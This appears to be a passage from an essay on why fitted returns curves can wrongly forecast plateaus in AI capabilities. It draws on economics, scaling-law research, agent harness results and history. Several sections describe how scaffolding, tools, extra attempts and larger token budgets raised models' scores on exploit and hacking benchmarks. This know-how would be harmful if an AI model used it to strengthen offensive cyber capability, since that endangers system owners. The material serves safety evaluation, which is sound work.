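The economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists would estimate a model of the economy from data gathered under past policies, then use it to simulate new policies with the same parameters. Lucas objected that the parameters reflect people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, so the parameters change too.

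One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a fixed share of what they regard as their permanent income, and their income also has temporary ups and downs. The measured effect of an extra dollar of income on spending is then that share multiplied by the fraction of income variation that is permanent. To use invented numbers, if people spend 90% of permanent income and three quarters of the variation is permanent, the effect is about 68 cents. If a new policy makes income less steady, so that only half of the variation is permanent, the effect falls to 45 cents. More data from before the policy would only make the 68-cent estimate more precise.

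Lucas stressed that his complaint was about the difference between the true structure before a policy change and the true structure after it, not about estimation error. He accepted that the models of his day forecast well over short periods, but argued that this success was no evidence that they would be accurate under a new policy. Similarly, if an evaluator has predicted several scores correctly under technique 1, that success is no evidence that technique 1's ceiling will hold after people switch to a new technique.

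The causes differ, since a language model does not revise its expectations when someone invents a better agent program. Both cases involve the assumption that a parameter estimated under one arrangement will hold under another. A break does not make the old model useless. Hendry and Mizon point out that forecasts often fail for reasons unrelated to policy, and that a model can forecast badly while still describing a policy's effects well. Similarly, technique 1's curve still describes technique 1 correctly after technique 2 arrives.

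### Breaks within a single curve

A milder form of the problem can occur without any change of technique. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for curves that follow one power law for a while and then bend into another. For a curve with one bend, or break, and no lower limit on the error, it is

y = b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1 × f)

Here y is the model's error, and x is whatever the researchers increase, such as training data. The constants b and c0 set the height and slope of the first stretch. The break is at d, c1 is the change in slope, and a smaller f makes the break sharper.

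Only the last factor describes the break. With c1 = 1 and f = 0.1, that factor is 0.9999 when x is half of d, and 0.5 when x is twice d. Anyone whose data stop at half of d would have to measure the error to about one part in 10,000 to detect the break, yet by twice d the error will be half of what the first power law predicts.

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of prediction on a small neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers. They trained it on 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 examples. To predict the rest of the curve, they needed results from training sets of at least 720. Even when they simulated the curve without noise, as if averaging infinitely many runs, they needed points from 415 or more. Extra runs could therefore reduce the data needed after the break, but could not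 replace it. They concluded that there was no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. When the data included the region around a break, their formula gave the best extrapolations among five formulas on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

A Bayesian forecast can represent more uncertainty, but only about possibilities its prior includes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network on artificial curves to predict a range of outcomes instead of a single line. They note that a flat stretch may mean the error has levelled off or is about to drop sharply. But when the observed part of an artificial curve ended with the error falling, they allowed no further break after it. Their reason was that "almost anything could happen", and allowing for it would have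 made the predictions too uncertain and less accurate. That is a reasonable choice for predicting typical curves, but the resulting ranges don't account for a new break.

A break of this kind occurs at a particular level of effort, so an evaluator who keeps increasing effort will eventually reach it. But an evaluator can't reach technique 2 by putting more effort into technique 1. They could run the same agent program for a billion tokens per attempt and learn nothing about how the model would do with a better program.

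### If the ceilings depend on each other

The derivation assumed that technique 1's parameters are independent of technique 2's, but there is good reason to reject that assumption because both techniques use the same model. A model that lacks the chemistry knowledge a set of tasks requires will probably do badly with any agent program, so a low ceiling under one technique should lower expectations for the next.

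This objection is right, and it changes the forecast. The prior now includes p(θ2 | θ1), the probability of technique 2's parameters given technique 1's. After the test, the evaluator's beliefs about θ2 are the average of this term over the values of θ1 that remain plausible. The scores still inform the evaluator about θ2 only through what they reveal about θ1. Once the evaluator knows θ1 exactly, more scores can't reduce the uncertainty that remains in p(θ2 | θ1).

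Another invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Before testing, an evaluator expects a ceiling of 50% for technique 1 (A1) and 65% for technique 2 (A2). The evaluator's uncertainty about each ceiling is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the correlation between the two is ρ (rho). After the evaluator learns A1 exactly, A2 has a mean of 65 + ρ(A1 − 50) percent and a standard deviation of 20√(1 − ρ²) points. The chance that technique 2 arrives in time is again 30%. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of A2, followed by the overall chance that the best ceiling passes 60%.

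| Correlation | A2 if A1 is 40% | Chance of passing 60% | A2 if A1 is 50% | Chance of passing 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 ± 20 | 18% | 65 ± 20 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 60 ± 17 | 15% | 65 ± 17 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 57 ± 12 | 12% | 65 ± 12 | 20% |
| 1 | exactly 55 | 0% | exactly 65 | 30% |

When technique 1 levels off at 40%, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the chance from 18% to 12%. The data help, but 12% is still far above the near-zero chance that the fitted curve gives. Only a perfect correlation would let the evaluator know where the next technique will level off. Even then, if technique 1 levels off at 50%, the evaluator knows that technique 2 would pass the threshold but not whether it will arrive in time.

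The curve can't predict when the next technique will arrive because it plots scores against effort rather than time. In principle, an evaluator could measure the whole curve in an afternoon. A prior could link the ceiling to the arrival date, for example by assuming that people look harder for new techniques when the old one stops improving. The scores would then change the expected date, but only because of that assumption.

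Technique 1's scores don't show how strong the correlation is either. In the example, the prior for A1 is the same whatever the value of ρ, so scores that depend only on technique 1 are equally likely under every value of ρ. Estimating ρ requires comparing several models on which people have tried both techniques. Even whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on why the curve flattened. If the model lacks knowledge, a low ceiling suggests that the next one will be low too. If the agent program tightly limits the number of turns, a low ceiling may mean that a better program has more to gain.

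Dependence between techniques becomes much more useful once someone has tried the new one. Caballero and colleagues give cases in which only one of the fitted points lay beyond the last break. One point can't determine a curve alone, but with the earlier points it was enough to extrapolate accurately. In the 40% example, suppose technique 2 has the same midpoint and steepness as technique 1. One score of 60% at 16 million tokens would then put technique 2's ceiling at about 64%.

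Hendry and Mizon separate unknown breaks from known changes whose effects economists can partly measure, and they suggest adding the estimated effect of a known change to the forecast. An evaluator can do this for a technique that people have already tested on similar models, but has no measured effect to add for a technique that nobody has tried.

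## What a new technique does to the returns curve

Researchers have measured the effects of many new techniques by running the same model with and without them. A technique may make good outputs more likely, pick better among the outputs, add tools or information, remove a limit on useful effort, or train the model further. Some techniques only shift the curve to the left, so the model reaches the same scores with less effort but has the same ceiling. Others raise the ceiling, or let extra effort keep helping past the point where it used to stop, and these can invalidate a forecast based on the old curve.

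### Training recipes with different ceilings

Some of the cleanest measurements come from training, where researchers can change one part of a recipe and keep the rest. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) on reinforcement-learning runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems. Here, effort is measured in GPU-hours and the technique is the training recipe. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each, and recorded the average share of correct answers. They fitted the log-sigmoid to these scores, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, which made the fits more stable.

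Forecasts within one recipe worked well. For the final recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. On a larger model, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. Three separate ScaleRL runs had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1.

The ceilings of different recipes were further apart, and one of the largest differences came from a rounding problem. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model. Each update depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two programs calculate for the same token. The programs do the arithmetic slightly differently, so the ratio is slightly wrong, and the worst errors arise in the model's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise 32-bit numbers for that layer in both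 programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

That gain is more than four times the 0.02 margin. Both ceilings are extrapolations, and the comparisons of single changes began with runs of only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so the exact gain is uncertain. But a forecaster with only the first recipe's scores would have reported a ceiling of about 0.52, no matter how many of those scores they had.

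The size of the gain also depended on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as before, but the larger model did worse. Similarly, a better loss function (the formula that turns rewards into updates) raised the ceiling by a large margin in the basic recipe but mostly made training faster in the finished one. So an evaluator can't add up the gains that several techniques produced separately, or assume that a gain measured in one setup will carry over to another.

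A technique with a higher ceiling can also perform worse at first. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum length of an answer during training from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly early on but levelled off higher. Larger batches of problems per update had the same effect. In an invented example, two techniques follow log-sigmoids that start at zero with B = 1. The old technique has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint at one unit of effort, and the new one has a ceiling of 70% and a midpoint at three units. At one unit the old technique leads by 25% to 17.5%. They are equal at four units, and at 16 the new one leads by 59% to 47%. An evaluator who compared them only below four units would have rejected the new technique.

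### Producing a right answer and picking it out

When a model makes several attempts at a task, it can fail because every attempt is wrong or because the selection rule picks a wrong attempt over a right one. *Coverage* is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so only the first kind of failure lowers it. Coverage rises with k as described earlier, while the single-attempt score stays the same.

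The difference between the two is how much a better selection rule could raise the score without changing the model or its outputs. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A single attempt scores 30%. A majority vote over many attempts almost always picks the common wrong answer, so its score falls towards zero as attempts are added. With a checker that recognises the right answer, the score would be 97% after ten attempts.

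*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024), which METR quotes, found this pattern. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising as the number of attempts increased ten-thousandfold. But when answers were chosen by majority vote or by a reward model, a model trained to grade answers, scores levelled off after several hundred attempts. An evaluator who plotted only the majority-vote score would have seen a plateau that an automatic checker could remove.

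Agents show the same gap. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that parallel attempts helped less than they could have because the agents often failed to choose a right answer they had produced. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders score against doctors' criteria, McFadyen and colleagues saw models reach a good answer and then move away from it. A small pilot suggested that using a language model to choose among the submissions could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

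An evaluator can therefore partly foresee this kind of improvement by measuring coverage from existing attempts, even if nobody has yet built the selector that would turn it into a score. However, coverage overstates the headroom on tasks where guessing works. Random guesses on four-option questions reach 94% coverage after ten attempts. How much coverage matters also depends on whether the people who might misuse a model can check its answers, as they can when trying to break into a computer system.

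Predicting coverage for more attempts than the evaluator has made is harder. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual approach of fitting a straight line to coverage on logarithmic axes. The share of unsolved tasks may be a sum of two power laws, one that dominates when attempts are few and a slower one that dominates later. A line fitted to results from few attempts would then follow the first and miss the second. They instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the spread of success rates across tasks, and calculated coverage from that. They also gave the hardest tasks more of the attempts. Using 10,000 attempts across a whole dataset, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts per task much more closely than earlier predictions had.

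The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same fixed chance of success. It therefore leaves out techniques in which the model uses earlier failures, such as repairing a program after reading the error message.

It also assumes a shape for the spread of success rates, which the data alone can't confirm. Suppose a model makes one attempt per task and succeeds on 10%. Coverage will approach 100% with more attempts if the model has a 10% chance on every task, but will stay at 10% if it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never the rest. A second attempt per task would distinguish these two cases, but not every more complicated mixture. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that with n attempts per task, the pooled results determine coverage for up to n attempts but generally not beyond, even with unlimited tasks.

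They estimated the ambiguity using public data from Brown and colleagues that include 10,000 attempts per task. With only 16 attempts per task, the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and over 2,600 in the worst. When the model solves nearly every task, even a factor that large may change the share solved by only a few percentage points. For one set of school mathematics problems, 64 attempts per task were enough to determine the unsolved share almost exactly.

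Singh and Singh also give bounds on the share of tasks left unsolved. If a share f is unsolved after n attempts per task, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between f^(k/n) and f. With 20% unsolved after 16 attempts, the share unsolved after 1,000 could be anywhere from nearly zero to 20%. An evaluator could report that range next to any single forecast.

Coverage can also help an evaluator choose between one long session and several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens using Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Taking the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt ten times out of eleven. At small budgets, several agents gained faster than that in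 one session. By the largest budgets, all four had slowed to less than 400 points per tenfold increase, averaged over the benchmarks. From there, an evaluator would gain more by starting new sessions than by extending one, provided there is a way to identify the best result.

### Tools and information

Tools can raise scores far above the ceiling of a curve fitted to results without them. *Proof of Time* (2026) is a benchmark on which models judge scientific ideas using only evidence from before a cut-off date. On its tasks about faculty members, models answering directly scored near zero, so a saturating fit to those scores would have had a ceiling near zero. Agents that could use tools to search the evidence got about two thirds right. The evidence did not contain the answers, so the gain came from making better use of it. The effect was much smaller on other kinds of task.

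Telling a model whether its answers are right can also change what it produces. McFadyen and colleagues let a model answer repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. The repeat answers added 25 points when the program told the model whether it had been right, and 9 points when it didn't. These figures credit the best answer, so part of each gain comes from having more attempts. Feedback also helped on software repair but made no significant difference on three other benchmarks. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

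### Budget caps that look like plateaus

SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks, often comes with a limit of 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues equate to about 16 million tokens. If an evaluator allows 30 million tokens but keeps the turn limit, attempts will end at around 16 million and the curve will be flat after that. Lifting the limit extends the old curve rather than introducing a new technique, because the agent continues as before. Compaction, in which the program replaces old material with a summary, is a new technique because the agent then works from different text.

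Records of failed attempts help show why the curve flattened. If a limit stopped most attempts, that limit probably caused the plateau. If the agents gave up or kept submitting the same answer with tokens left, the technique or the model is the more likely cause.

In July 2026, AISI reported that ordinary token caps had hidden some of what models can do. Models solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. AISI counted only the successes that came within each budget, so the rise reflects larger budgets and not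 a better technique.

Token caps reduce measured performance most on long tasks. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also gain more from large budgets, so a low cap makes progress look slower. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

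Small gains near a cap can also be mistaken for a plateau. On TerminalBench, raising the budget from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added only 1.3 points on average, but the budget grew by just 37%, so the gain corresponds to about 9 points per tenfold increase. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens by McFadyen and colleagues' one-point test.

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to 10 million tokens added about 0.3 points. Letting models resubmit still helped. The share of conversations in which a model passed a fixed quality threshold rose by 14 percentage points between its first answer and its best one, and 90% of that gain came by the third answer.

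The plateau that *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found in long single sessions also depends on the technique. The study left out methods that compress the agent's context, on the grounds that they don't add compute. AISI's long runs relied on such a method.

### Gains beyond the training length

Older models often stopped improving early. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, many lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added cost. AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from about November 2025 kept improving at much larger budgets. Older models gained less with the same type of agent program, which suggests the models themselves had changed, although AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the program.

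Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, and each training run has a maximum amount of compute per task. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that in early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, this maximum also limited how much compute was useful after training. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task would not have benefited from a million. Some later models keep improving with far more tokens than they used in training, which Tillman calls *compute extrapolation*.

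To keep a few unusually long tasks from distorting the comparison, Tillman defines the training length N so that 99% of the training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. One measure of extrapolation is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The other is a slope p, which compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the curve below N would predict:

performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

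Here f is the curve fitted below N. If f gives 40% at N and 60% at ten times N, but the model scores 50% at ten times N, then p is 0.5. An early reasoning model would have a p near zero, and its curve would flatten just past N, no matter how steep it had been before.

People outside the company that trained a model usually don't know N, so they can't tell whether their measurements stop below it. Because training lengths are private, Tillman's account of why the early models stopped is partly an inference, but it fits AISI's results and those of ScaleRL, where longer answers raised the ceiling. Tillman expects further gains from better management of the model's context and from many agents working together, perhaps first in mathematics and cybersecurity, where partial progress is easy to recognise. Any of those gains that come from the agent program could also extend the curve of a model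 that evaluators have already tested.

### One model in two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, tests models in two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction tripled the score of the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

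The difference was larger still for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model. These scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, successive increases in reasoning effort added 16, 4.5 and 3.4 points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such flattening as typical when a single model thinks for longer. An evaluator extrapolating from those four scores would have had no reason to expect 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. The new technique also reduced the effort required, with adapter runs using about half as many tokens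 on games that Astra solved in both setups.

By November 2026, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it scored 100% only with the adapter.

Some press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Astra scores 62.7% on that setup, so the new model accounts for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter accounts for the remaining 37 points. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. A safety evaluator who wants to know what Astra can do needs the 99.9% figure, because customers can use the same settings.

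### Whether training elicits an ability or creates one

The adapter left Astra itself unchanged, so Astra must already have had the ability to solve the games. But further training may either bring out an ability the model already had or give it a new one. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) separate these cases using accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within a finite budget. Training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours in this set more common, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

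Large gains don't prove creation. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Under that penalty, the best possible result is

q(y) ∝ p0(y) × e^(R(y)/β)

where p0(y) is the original probability of an answer y, q(y) is its new probability, R(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A right answer that the model gave once in a thousand attempts becomes one that it gives about 96% of the time. The single-attempt score rises enormously, although a thousand attempts would probably have produced the answer before training. An answer with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

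Coverage therefore offers a practical test. If the original model finds the answer in some of its attempts, later training on that kind of task mostly elicits an existing ability. In the data that Singh and Singh analysed, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 programming-contest problems. Training that enabled it to solve some of them would count as creating an ability for anyone with a budget of 10,000 attempts. With ten million attempts, the original model might have solved a few of them anyway. Li and Liu accept that the boundary between elicitation and creation depends on the budget and on how people sample from the model.

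There is evidence that long training can cross that boundary. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which a small model learned solution strategies beyond those of the original model after 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Li and Liu add that search, tools and interaction with an environment can also expand what a model can reach. A technique labeled "elicitation" may therefore do more than bring out what was already present.

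A forecaster has to count both the skills that training uncovers and the skills it teaches, because a model that can help someone break into a power company is equally dangerous either way. Unlimited training could make any model much stronger, so the forecast should limit training, like other kinds of effort, to what a plausible actor could afford and has the access to carry out. That limit is far higher for a model with downloadable weights than for one that a company keeps on its own servers.

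That training can take little compute relative to building the model. Khatri and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute of the original training. An evaluator who runs the existing model many times can find early signs of an ability that training could elicit, but may find no trace of one that training would create.

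## What happened after plateaus were forecast

Several predictions that AI performance would improve slowly or level off can now be checked against later results. Of the four cases below, only the last used a saturating fit. In the others, researchers extended a log-linear trend, published low scores that seemed to show models lacked a skill, or concluded from disappointing new models that progress was slowing. A forecast can also fail without any new technique, so each case needs its own explanation.

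### Mathematics, 2021 to 2022

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. The language models tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the problems. Size seemed to help very little. The smallest version of GPT-2, with about 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 5.4%, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%.

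That is a gain of 1.5 points from a fifteenfold increase in size, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the log-linear trend continued. GPT-3, one of the largest models of the time, had 1.75 × 10^11.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made a similar estimate in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on these problems and extended the log-linear trend. The trend implied that a model would need 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 model, to solve 80% of the problems.

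Neither estimate came from a saturating fit. Both were large because the slopes were shallow, and a slope depends on the technique just as a ceiling does. The researchers understood this. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better results would probably require new algorithms, and Cobbe and colleagues tested a new technique in the same paper as their estimate. They trained a second model to judge solutions, generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one it rated highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion that answered without it.

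Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, then organised a forecasting contest. In August 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Their central forecast for MATH in 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the best score in June 2022 was 50.3%.

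The result came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) at Google described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* just before the deadline. They trained PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They showed the model four worked solutions before each problem so that it would write out its reasoning, then took a majority vote over many answers.

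| Model | Parameters | One answer | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 8.8% | – |
| Minerva | 8 billion | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM and the largest Minerva are the same size, so the rise from 8.8% to 33.6% came from further training, and the rise from there to 50.3% came from voting. When voting was used, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with about 10^24 times fewer parameters than the extrapolation predicted would be needed.

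The new technique also made the slope steeper. Between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters, Minerva's single-answer score rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 points for GPT-2. Extending Minerva's line gives a score of 40% at about 2 trillion parameters.

The original extrapolation was fragile even apart from Minerva. It extended a trend measured over a fifteenfold range across 26 further tenfold increases. PaLM without the extra training scored 1.5% at 8 billion parameters and 8.8% at 540 billion, or about 4 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 3 × 10^19 parameters, far fewer than 10^35 but still far more than anyone could build. A better estimate of the old slope would therefore have lowered the parameter count enormously but, unlike the new technique, would not have changed the conclusion.

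On GSM8K, the largest Minerva model reached 78.5% with voting, just under the 80% that had been forecast to require 10^16 parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, although its training data included some of the benchmark's training problems.

The contest forecasters also underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, where they predicted 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. But progress was slower than they expected on a benchmark of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering with the images.

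### Computer security, 2024

Tests of computer security skills are a more direct case, because other researchers raised low published scores within months, in one case using models of the same generation. Nobody fitted a curve to these scores, but readers could easily have taken them as a measure of what the models could do.

In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta tested whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs written for the test. They concluded that models needed further work to become proficient. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score was 0.05 on buffer overflow tasks and 0.24 on advanced memory corruption tasks.

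Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's security research team published *Project Naptime*. They let models write out their reasoning and gave them an interactive environment, tools such as a debugger, automatic checking of results and several independent attempts. The best scores rose to 1.00 and 0.76. Shah and colleagues cite this twentyfold improvement in their argument for safety margins.

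The twentyfold gain applies only to the first group of tasks, where the starting score was close to zero. On the second group, the score roughly tripled. Glazunov and Brand also changed several things at once, including the number of attempts, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. But most of the changes were to the technique, and the gain didn't require a new generation of models.

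The explanation is less clear for the other benchmark, InterCode-CTF. It has 100 tasks from a high-school hacking contest, and each task requires the solver to find a hidden piece of text. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reported a score of 29% in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Later that year, Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues reached 72% with an agent program called EnIGMA. In December, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached 95% in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*.

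The Palisade agent made a plan, alternated between reasoning and running commands, used ordinary tools and could try each task several times. Turtayev and colleagues argued that the models' hacking abilities were still underelicited, because this simple design solved many tasks in one or two turns.

But the models had changed as well. Google DeepMind had tested its first Gemini models, while Palisade used newer models from OpenAI, including an early reasoning model. The rise from 29% to 95% therefore combines better models with better elicitation, and separating their effects would require running Palisade's agent program on the older Gemini models. An evaluator who credited all 66 points to elicitation would overestimate how much it can raise a typical model's score.

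### Reports of slowing progress, late 2024

Several of the "scaling wall" reports appeared in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

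Sutskever's remark was about pre-training, but many readers took it as a forecast for AI in general. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September, using the technique that would overturn this broader forecast. The Reuters article discussed the model as a possible way forward.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, is the most careful measurement of what happened next. It examines four measures of progress: Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks; METR's *50% time horizon*, which is like AISI's time horizon except that the model needs to succeed only half the time; an index built from several mathematics benchmarks; and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

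Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, for a constant rate of progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third let the line bend once, at a date the software selected. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. For the time horizon, Epoch AI fitted the curves to its logarithm, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

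To compare the curves, Epoch AI used *expanding-window validation*, which imitates real forecasting. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early date, between January 2024 and January 2025 depending on the measure, and recorded the errors on later data. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each cut-off.

The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Compared with the other models, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend about two to three times as steep. A forecast that extended the old line would have been too low by the size of the jump immediately, and after a year by a further one to two years of progress at the old rate.

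Epoch AI then checked whether dropping single models or short stretches of data changed the ranking. Several upward-bending curves still fit almost as well as the best one, so the data show that progress sped up but do not determine the new rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the settings in which companies have recently concentrated their reinforcement learning. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

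The timing makes reasoning the leading explanation, but several things changed within the same few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, models wrote out longer reasoning, and users applied more computing power to each answer. Epoch AI cautions that the label "reasoning" covers all of these changes. The models were also newly trained, so the acceleration does not show how much GPT-4 could have improved with better elicitation. In that respect the case resembles Minerva more than Project Naptime.

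The study is limited as evidence about forecasting a plateau because none of its eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch AI tested whether progress sped up, not whether an S-curve would have predicted better. The reports about pre-training could have been accurate even though the conclusion many people drew about AI in general was wrong.

The two-line model also could not have predicted the arrival of reasoning models, because in mid-2024 there were no public ones to fit a second line to. Clements and Hendry's switch has the same problem.

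### An S-curve fitted to time horizons, 2026

METR's time horizons gave rise to a forecast with an actual ceiling. METR has human experts and AI agents attempt the same software tasks. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the fitted chance of success is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the standard S-curve and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. In 2025, METR reported that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

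Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no built-in maximum, so in principle it can keep growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau was about as well supported by the data. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

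Here d is the release date and γ (gamma) is the ceiling. The two deltas set the steepness and the date of the midpoint. The fitted midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. If the fit was right, growth in the time horizon was already slowing.

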